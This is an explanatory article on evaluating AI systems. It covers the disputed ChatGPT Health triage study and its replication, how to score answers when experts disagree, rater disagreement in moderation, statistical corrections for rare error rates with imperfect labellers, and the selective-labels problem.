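| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

*Responses that under-triaged the patient.*

Asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The 16 responses to each vignette were also very similar, so by the design-effect formula the 64 responses provide about as much information as six independent ones. A reviewer in the study's *Peer Review File* made a similar point about the whole experiment, noting that the researchers had not really tested the chatbot 960 times if most of the variations did not change its answers.

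Including the textbook cases lowers the under-triage rate to 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates the share of real emergencies the chatbot would miss, because the researchers did not choose the six conditions to match the emergencies users have.

The labels are open to question too. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) credits them to "three independent physicians". The three worked independently of one another, but they all co-wrote the study, and one had compiled the guidelines they used. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.90. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 25% of cases, for example, a kappa of 0.90 means agreement on 92.5%. This shows that three colleagues read the same guidelines in much the same way, but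 other doctors might have chosen different labels.

OpenAI objected to the format. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers had prompted the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

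Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that real patients give less complete information than the vignettes, so real performance is unlikely to be better. A randomised experiment that Ranji describes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* gives them some support. Language models gave accurate triage advice when working alone but did much worse when ordinary people supplied the information. Some users left out details and others misread the answers. This gives reason to doubt that real use is safer than the test, but it doesn't show that a chatbot forced to answer with a letter would have told a patient the same thing.

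### The replication

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the result came from the way the questions had been asked. ChatGPT Health was not available where they work, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their first study used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models chose the correct level of urgency 63.6% of the time when given exam-style instructions, and 70.1% of the time when given an ordinary patient's message and allowed to answer freely. The format had the largest effect in an asthma case, which was run 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in free text, all three recommended it in all 25 runs.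 Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The second study tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. It varied the wording of the question and the format of the answer separately. Two language models acted as judges and converted each free-text answer into a letter.

| Question | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
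|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, free text did worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues explain the reversal partly by differences between the cases. Their ketoacidosis patient, for example, was much more obviously ill than the original one. The first study had also changed several things at once. Their main explanation is the step in which a judge turns prose into a letter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because judges also converted the free-text answers in the first study, where free text did better. They argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but have withdrawn that as a general claim.

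The 50% in the last row is close to the original 51.6%, but it seems to reflect how the answers were scored. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had received a C. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached. Since the scale has no letter for same-day care, they often chose C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

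The advice itself may have differed between formats, not just the scoring. Each format produced a new response, and being forced to choose may lead a model to give different advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate changes in advice from changes in scoring. A real patient would also read the prose rather than the answer letter. Someone who reads "be seen today" late in the evening might wait until morning, and an evaluator could learn this only by studying what patients do.

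The replication also checked the judges. A doctor labelled a sample of 24 free-text answers, deliberately chosen to include many difficult ones, and then reviewed 15 where the doctor's label had conflicted with the benchmark or with both judges. The doctor agreed with at least one judge on all 15 about what the model had literally recommended, but gave an answer within the benchmark's accepted range on only 6 when asked what care the patient should have. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the benchmark's medical standard, not the meaning of the models' answers.

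The doctor also thought C was appropriate for the asthma patient in the version without test results. According to Medical Economics, Ramaswamy had told NBC News that any doctor would send that patient to the emergency room. The doctor's dissent refutes that claim, but one doctor's judgment of a few hard cases can't show that the label is wrong. The doctor is also an author of the replication, just as the original labellers are authors of the original study.

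### What survives of each side's claim

The evidence does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies, because that figure depends mostly on one asthma patient whose correct label is disputed.

The case against the chatbot is stronger when the prompt includes that patient's test results. These included low oxygen, reduced airflow and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which can mean that a patient is becoming too tired to breathe. ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide as a warning sign but still chose C in 13 of 16 responses. In the replication, six other models received the same prompt, including the requirement to answer with a letter, and chose D in all 12 runs, so the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's answer. ChatGPT Health may have run on a weaker model, since the original study's log lists a small version of GPT-5.

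The version without test results is a poor basis for blaming anyone, because the researchers removed the measurements but kept the label D, and the measurements were much of the reason for that label. The six models chose D in only 4 of 12 runs, and the doctor in the replication agreed with the other 8.

Some of the original findings don't depend on a correct answer, because they compare the chatbot's responses with each other. One patient described suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message, the banner appeared in none of the 16. Doctors who disagree about how urgently this patient needs care can still agree that normal blood tests are no reason to hide the crisis line. In vignettes with two acceptable letters, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when the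 message mentioned another person's opinion, compared with 3.3% when it didn't.

Mount Sinai quoted Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". Little data supports this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses for patients who had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 for those with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from one scenario. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

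The replication shows that the answer format can change a triage score a great deal. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe, or that free conversation is safer than requiring the model to answer with a letter. Its emergency rates come from the same four vignettes, so it also has the weakness criticised in it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to the replication. They had answered some of the same objections during peer review, when a reviewer suggested letting the chatbot respond freely and sorting the answers afterwards. They kept the forced choice between letters because it made the scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation, but they listed it among the study's limitations. The judges' trouble classifying same-day advice suggests that this concern about interpretation had some merit, although a reproducible score can still measure the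 wrong thing.

The product has changed since then. It launched to American adults on 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer model whose answers a panel of physicians rated above answers written by other physicians. Such ratings measure the average quality of answers, not how often the model misses emergencies.

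An outside test is closer to the disputed question. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in July and let them answer freely. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk questions, or 8%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 19%.

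### Scoring without a single right answer

The simplest solution is to accept a range of answers. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the panel's preferred level of urgency on 77.3% of questions and was within the acceptable range on 88.7%, so accepting the range turned 17 errors into correct answers. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, accepting a range raised ChatGPT's score from 63.3% to 80.0%.

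Accepting a range of answers can also hide a tendency to choose the less urgent one. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists 24 vignettes for which either C or the more urgent D was acceptable. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of its responses to these and almost never chose anything less urgent, so nearly all its responses counted as correct. If the physicians had also accepted C for the asthma patient, only the ketoacidosis vignettes would have required D, and the under-triage rate for emergencies would have been 5 in 32, or 16%. If they had required D for all 28 vignettes, it would have been about 70%. Both rates and the reported 51.6% are based on the same chatbot answers, so an evaluator who publishes only the 51.6% leaves out how much the result depends on the physicians' choices.

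Evaluators should fix the ranges before they see any outputs, as Xiao and colleagues did. Otherwise they may widen a range to excuse an answer they like. Xiao and colleagues also removed any question for which their panel couldn't settle on a standard. That makes the scores cleaner, but they then apply only to questions on which doctors can agree, and a patient can't know whether theirs is one of them.

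Another approach is to keep every expert's answer. Suppose three of five doctors choose D for a patient and two choose C. An evaluator can score each answer by the share of doctors who chose it, so D gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4. The average score over many patients is the chance that the system agrees with a randomly chosen doctor. No answer can get more than 0.6 for this patient, so the evaluator should also report the highest possible score.

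If the system gives probabilities, the evaluator can compare these with the doctors' answers using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability of D and each doctor's answer, counting D as 1 and C as 0. Lower is better. A system that gives D a probability of 60% scores

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

while one that is certain of D scores 0.40. The Brier score therefore rewards a system for recognising that doctors are divided. Asking a chatbot how confident it is may not provide a useful probability, though. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

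When three of five doctors vote to send a patient to hospital, all five might think the chance of an emergency is about 5% and disagree about whether that is enough to justify the trip. The 60% vote share therefore can't be used as the probability q in the rule for when to act.

David Stutz and colleagues developed a third method in *Evaluating AI Systems under Uncertain Ground Truth* (2023), which deals with programs that identify skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had listed the conditions they thought each photograph might show, from most to least likely. Evaluators usually combine such lists into one answer and treat it as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to estimate the probability that each condition was the correct top answer. A program's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the average, across all photographs, of the probability that its answer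 is correct.

A simplified version with two possible answers shows how this works. Suppose we want to know what most doctors would say, and before asking anyone we treat every split between C and D as equally likely. After three of five doctors choose D, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 66% that most doctors would choose D. An answer of D therefore earns 0.66 and an answer of C earns 0.34. Larger or more united panels change the result:

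| Doctors who chose D | Score for D by share of doctors | Score for D by uncertainty-adjusted accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

With 50 doctors, we can be fairly sure the majority favours D, even though four in ten disagree. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is therefore useful when a small panel leaves the best answer in doubt, but much less useful when people disagree about values, because the minority's view no longer affects the score once the panel is large enough.

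Stutz and colleagues found considerable uncertainty about the correct answer in a large share of their cases. The usual method overestimated how well the programs performed. Allowing for the uncertainty could change a result by several percentage points, which can be more than the difference between two competing programs.

### When moderators' raters disagree

Companies usually train and test moderation software on posts that several people have rated, and take the majority's answer as correct. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues examined how much this practice overstates the software's performance. They estimated how often raters would contradict themselves if asked about the same post twice, and removed that inconsistency from the data. They then compared the software's output with each rater's stable opinion instead of the majority's answer. For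 detecting toxic comments, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

The fall doesn't mean that the software had become worse at its task. Suppose raters are unanimous about half of all comments and split six to four on the other half. Software that always gives the majority's answer is 100% accurate by the usual method, but it agrees with individual raters only

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

of the time. Nothing that gives everyone the same answer can do better. The 0.73 describes software from 2021 and is now history, but a modern language model has the same kind of ceiling if it makes one decision per comment.

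Later researchers tried to preserve the disagreement. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and others trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a comment. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury, for example requiring that half its members be women, and the model predicts the jury's verdict. When people with moderation experience chose their own juries, 14% of decisions changed. Lora Aroyo and colleagues collected the DICES data (2023), in which 123 people judged the safety of each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. With so many raters per conversation, researchers can check whether people of different ages or backgrounds consistently disagree, which they can't do with three or five. A 2025 competition called Learning with Disagreements scored systems on how well they predicted either the spread of answers or each person's answer.

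Keeping every rater's answer also preserves some mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find them. Four people labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label, then later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. A label was probably a mistake if the rater rejected their own explanation for it. If they stand by the explanation, evaluators have more reason to treat the label as a real difference of opinion.

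### Whose judgement should count

Majority vote works well when the question has a factual answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. A vote is also easy to explain, and it gives no single rater control over the result. Even a platform that records every rater's opinion needs a way to turn those opinions into a decision about each post.

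The argument fails when some raters can see something that the others can't. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group that recognises a certain phrase as a threat, and nobody else does. With five randomly chosen raters, the majority will recognise the threat 5.8% of the time. With 25 raters, that falls to less than 0.1%. Adding raters usually makes a majority vote more reliable, but here it makes the wrong answer almost certain. About a third of the five-person panels would not include anyone from the group, so the evaluators might not find out that raters disagree.

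Giving the affected group more votes would fix this example, but someone has to decide which group is affected. The people a post threatens and the user who may lose an account both have an obvious claim to be counted. Members of a group also disagree, and choosing a few to represent the rest can hide their disagreement. The jury method makes these choices visible but leaves them to whoever sets up the jury.

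Whose judgment an evaluator should rely on depends partly on what is being measured. An evaluator should ask people trained in Meta's rules whether software follows them, but has to ask users, including the ones who receive threats, whether they feel threatened by what the software leaves up. Software can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and averaging the two would hide that. Similarly, doctors are the right people to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound, but they can't tell an evaluator whether patients will understand it. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of triage tools for patients, used young, healthy graduate students as its non-clinician raters and recommends that future studies include people of different ages and states of health.

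An institution can also require more agreement for decisions that are harder to undo. If six of ten reviewers think an account deserves a permanent ban, a simple majority rule would close it for good. A platform could instead require nine votes for a permanent ban and impose a fixed-length suspension when only six reviewers vote for the ban. The suspension would also provide the intermediate penalty that the Oversight Board found missing at Meta.

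## Estimating a rare error rate with imperfect labels

Labels can be wrong even when nobody disputes the standard. A tired reviewer may misread a record, or a language model acting as a judge may mark a sound answer as a mistake. If we assume that every case has a right answer, we can describe a labeller's accuracy by its sensitivity (the share of the system's errors it flags) and its specificity (the share of correct outputs it marks as correct).

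### When most recorded errors are labelling mistakes

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 100,000 cases, a true error rate of 0.1%. The labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 90 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs. The evaluators record 1,089 errors, an apparent rate of 1.089%, which is almost 11 times the true rate. Of these recorded errors, 92% are labelling mistakes.

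Even a much better labeller can greatly inflate the estimate of a rare error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, about half of the recorded violations are false. Evaluators sometimes want to measure even lower rates. OpenAI's replay study forecast one kind of misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 good replies would add about ten false cases to that count.

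### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Evaluators who know the labeller's error rates can work backwards from the apparent rate. The apparent rate combines real errors that the labeller caught with correct outputs that it wrongly flagged:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

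Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the correct rate of 0.1%.

The correction fails completely if the labeller is as likely to flag a correct output as an error. The denominator is then zero, and the labels contain no information about the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. For rare errors, a more common problem is that nobody knows the specificity precisely enough. Here is the same apparent rate of 1.089%, corrected with slightly different values:

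| Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 98.8% | −0.125% |
| 98.9% | −0.012% |
| 99.0% | 0.100% |
| 99.1% | 0.212% |
| 99.2% | 0.324% |

If the assumed specificity is 0.2 percentage points too high, the corrected error rate is more than three times the true rate. If it is 0.2 points too low, the corrected rate is negative, and an evaluator who rounds negative results up to zero would report no errors in a set of cases that contains 100.

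The corrected rate depends far less on the sensitivity than on the specificity. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate only from 0.100% to 0.113%. At a true rate of 0.1%, a small mistake in the specificity shifts the result 999 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

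Evaluators need trusted labels for about 9,500 correct outputs to measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 points, and that still leaves the whole range in the table possible. They need about 190,000 to get the corrected rate to within 0.05 points. But if experts labelled 190,000 randomly chosen cases, they could count the errors directly, which would give the true rate to within about 0.014 points without any correction.

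The correction is therefore useful for rare errors mainly when evaluators can cheaply obtain outputs known to be correct, or already know the labeller's error rates from earlier work. Those earlier rates may not apply to the new evaluation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the method needs unbiased accuracy estimates for the specific application.

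*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how small the trusted sample can be. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, and the researchers corrected its counts over 65,704 pairs. They estimated its specificity from 94 pairs, of which it got 91 right, giving a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%. That precision may be enough to measure something common, but it would be useless for measuring an error rate of 0.1%.

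### Estimating accuracy with no perfect reference

Sometimes nobody has trusted labels at all. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate the accuracy of several raters from their answers alone. For a question with two possible answers, the method works as follows:

1. For each case, use the share of raters who flagged it as a first guess at the probability that it is an error.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall error rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
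3. Use Bayes' rule and these estimates to revise the probability for each case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

A rater who often contradicts the others gets a low estimated accuracy and has less influence on the result. The method can also overrule a majority. Suppose three raters each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and two of the three flag a case. If 1% of all cases are errors, the probability that this one is an error is 89%. If only 0.1% of cases are errors, the probability falls to 45%, so the case is probably not an error even though most of the raters flagged it.

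Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if evaluators apply both to two populations with different base rates. For example, two labellers could both check a batch of routine cases and a batch of difficult ones. In each batch, the evaluators observe how often both labellers flag a case, how often only the first does and how often only the second does. That gives six numbers from two batches, and there are six unknowns: two base rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. For a batch with base rate p, one of the six equations is

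P(both flag) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

In latent class methods, the class of each case (error or not) is latent, meaning hidden. With R tests, these methods need at least R / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*. That is two populations for two tests and one for three.

Hui and Walter's method assumes that each labeller is equally accurate in both populations. This conflicts with the method's need for different base rates, since a batch with more errors may also contain errors that are harder to label. The method also assumes conditional independence, as does the basic method of Dawid and Skene. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, under this assumption, once we know the true state of a case, one test's result tells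 us nothing more about the other's.

Shared blind spots break the assumption that labellers miss errors independently. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, and half are of a kind that neither of two labellers can detect. Each labeller independently catches 80% of the other 500, and neither ever flags a correct output. Each therefore flags 400 errors, 320 of which the other also flags. Because the first labeller caught 320 of the second's 400, its sensitivity appears to be 80%, which gives an estimated total of 400 / 0.8 = 500 errors. The true total is 1,000, and each labeller's true sensitivity is 40%. Adding more labellers with the same blind spot would make the evaluators more confident in the wrong total.

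Shared false alarms make the estimate too high. If two labellers catch all 100 errors in 100,000 cases but also flag the same 500 unusual but correct outputs, they agree on every case. The method will treat both as perfect and report 600 errors.

Veterinary researchers have dealt with this problem for years. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms to the model for dependence between their errors. Two language models with similar training data, or the same written instructions for judging, are in much the same position. But the extra terms add unknowns without adding data. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* says the main caveat of these methods is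 that their results depend on the chosen model. Even a modest number of expert labels can reveal a blind spot that agreement between labellers would hide.

### Combining many machine labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs some trusted labels but makes no assumption about how the machine goes wrong. A machine labels every case, experts label a small random sample, and the evaluators use the sample to measure how far off the machine's count is:

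estimate = machine's rate on all cases + (experts' rate on the sample − machine's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge marks 30% of 100,000 answers as wrong. Experts label 500 of the 100,000 answers and find that 20% are wrong, while the judge marks 28% of the same 500 as wrong. The judge's rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so we subtract 8 points from 30% and estimate that 22% of all the answers are wrong.

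The earlier labeller flags 1.089% of cases when the true rate is 0.1%. A trusted sample of 2,000 should contain about two errors and 22 flags, which would give an estimate of 0.089%, close to the true rate. But by chance the sample could easily contain 17 flags or 26, and with two errors the estimate would then be 0.339% or −0.111%. Because of the false alarms, the estimate has ten times the variance of one based on the experts' count alone, according to the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

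A later version, PPI++, reduces this noise by giving the machine's labels a weight λ:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (machine's rate on all cases − machine's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine's labels. The best weight depends on how closely the machine's labels track the experts'. In this example the best weight is about 0.08, so the result is almost the same as the experts' count.

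The possible saving is easy to calculate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the method reduces the number of trusted labels needed by about R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the machine's labels explain. Here is that saving for a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, assuming unlimited machine labels:

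| True error rate | Trusted labels saved |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

The labeller is equally accurate in every row. When errors are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, so they are weak evidence of where the real errors are.

Even these savings assume that the evaluators know the best weight, but they have to estimate it from the trusted sample. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. In that case, the experts' labels are all the same, so the estimated weight is zero. PPI++ then estimates an error rate of zero, and the usual formula gives an interval with no width. The rule of three at least gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

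*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ can do worse than using the trusted labels alone. This happens when the uncertainty about how the two sets of labels are related outweighs the benefit of using that relationship. The standard version also produces confidence intervals that are too narrow in small samples. In a test on protein data with 20 trusted labels, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the machine's predictions were good. Using separate trusted labels to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate largely fixes the intervals, but leaves fewer labels for each step.

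### Tests on language-model judges

Several groups have tested these corrections on language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They treated the votes as the truth and used a tenth of them to measure the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true share of wins in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat counting only the human votes used for the correction, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

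Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. Without correction, the intervals for some comparisons never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. The true win rates were all close to 50%, so these tests show how the methods perform with weak judges but not how they perform when errors are rare.

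Lee and colleagues show, however, that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the trusted cases have a different error rate from the cases under test, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In that situation, basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This matters for rare errors because evaluators often add extra errors to a trusted set to have enough to study. If they know how they chose the cases, they can also correct for the selection with weights, as in importance sampling.

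The judge's accuracy may also depend on which model it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, on which it was close to guessing. PPI++, with separate trusted labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

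The same thing could happen when a company compares two versions of its own system. Suppose both versions have a true error rate of 0.1%, but the new one writes in a style that raises the labeller's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%. If the evaluators keep using the old specificity, the new version's corrected error rate will be 0.32%, and they may reject a harmless update. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. But when errors are rare, this requires very many trusted labels for each version.

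Shen and colleagues try to estimate the failure rate more accurately from a small trusted sample by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the estimate's mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30% when trusted labels were scarcest. These gains are useful, but they don't make up for a trusted sample that contains almost no errors.

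Evaluators may only need to know whether an error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into the rate at which the judge should flag cases. If the judge is the labeller from the first example, a limit of 0.1% becomes a flagged rate of 1.089%, and a limit of 0.2% becomes 1.178%. Doubling the permitted error rate raises the expected number of flags by only about 8%, which a slight change in the judge's false alarm rate could easily hide.

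All these methods need labels that carry some information about the true errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automated quality check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover the true rate from a check that never flags anything. Its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen denominator is zero.

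The language-model judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had no category for such defects, so it recorded nearly all of them as problems with "brand voice". The company had also never connected the judge's scores to the check that could block a release, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The "one in five" in the title therefore measures the whole process rather than the judge's ability to spot defects. Before correcting a low flagged rate, evaluators should find out how the judge's verdicts are recorded and used.

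### More cases, better labels or a second look

With a limited budget, evaluators can label more cases, improve the labels or have experts recheck every flagged case. Labelling more cases helps least when false alarms outnumber errors. If labeller accuracy is known exactly, the corrected rate in the first example is uncertain by about 0.07 percentage points either way with 100,000 cases. A million cases would reduce this to 0.02 points, but uncertainty about the specificity could still change the corrected rate by several times that. Dobi and colleagues likewise report from Pinterest that a larger sample doesn't make the result more convincing when label quality is the limiting factor.

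Better labels reduce the main source of error. If three independent labellers with the original accuracy judge each case and the majority decides, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.03%, and 77% of the flags are real errors. Real labellers share some mistakes, so the gain will usually be smaller. In one of Pinterest's two tests, a majority vote of three human reviewers reduced false alarms by 1.9 percentage points compared with a single reviewer. A vote of three language models reduced them by 2.7 points but also lowered the share of violations found by 5 points. When violations are rare, reducing false alarms can make the estimated rate more accurate even if more violations are missed, but those misses make the method unsuitable for finding every dangerous post.

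Rechecking the flagged cases is often the way to improve the estimate with the least work. In the first example, experts would look at 1,089 cases instead of 100,000. If they made no mistakes, they would confirm 90 errors and remove all 999 false alarms. The resulting rate of 0.09% is close to the true rate, but only because the labeller happened to catch 90% of the errors.

Experts who recheck only the flagged cases don't see the errors that the labeller missed. They would confirm the same 90 errors if the system had made 1,000 and the labeller had caught only 9% of them. They also can't estimate the labeller's sensitivity from the rechecked cases, because it flagged all of them and its sensitivity would always appear to be 100%. The missed errors may be of a particular kind, such as those that are visible only when someone compares several parts of a conversation.

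Checking only suspicious increases has a similar effect. Pinterest treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until experts have reviewed the most influential flagged posts. This is reasonable because false alarms raise the measured rate, but a fall deserves the same scrutiny because the labeller may have started to miss violations. Pinterest also sends a random sample of posts to human reviewers, which can reveal when this happens.

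Evaluators can recheck the flagged cases and also check a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose experts recheck all 1,089 flagged cases and find no errors in a random sample of 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged cases. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among unflagged cases is 0.1%, or about 99 errors. The true overall rate is therefore between 0.09%, the rate confirmed by the recheck, and about 0.19%. If the experts had instead checked 4,089 cases chosen at random from the whole set, they would have expected to find four errors, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.25%.

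The experts should see the flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without the labeller's verdicts. Otherwise they may agree too readily with a flag or skim the unflagged cases. Even then, if the experts miss the same errors as the labeller, the upper limit of 0.19% will be too low.

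## When the decision hides its own outcome

Experts can recheck a chatbot's saved answer, but some decisions prevent the outcome that would be needed to check them. A judge who jails a defendant until trial won't find out whether that person would have come back to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which outcome data exist only for cases that received a particular decision.

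### Lenient and strict judges

Suppose a program predicts which defendants will miss their court dates, and an evaluator compares it with past decisions by judges. When the program and the judge disagree, court records show which of them was right only if the judge released the defendant. A jailed defendant had no chance to miss a court date, so there is no outcome to check. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a company that made small loans, which had repayment data only for the applicants its loan officers had approved.

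Only one kind of mistake is therefore visible. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, suggests that this may make decision-makers harsher, since nobody can blame them for an unnecessary refusal. A developer who counts only the visible mistakes will make a program harsher too.

Scoring the program only on released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges use information that isn't in the data. Suppose a judge releases young defendants with a criminal record only if their family comes to the hearing, and 10% of those released miss their court date. If the judge also released those without family support, 40% of them might miss theirs. A program trained on the released group would assign a 10% risk to every young defendant with a criminal record.

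Judges differ in strictness, and many courts assign cases to them more or less at random. In a guide to research that uses such differences, Leslie and her co-authors cite a 1932 study from New Jersey. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to him, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

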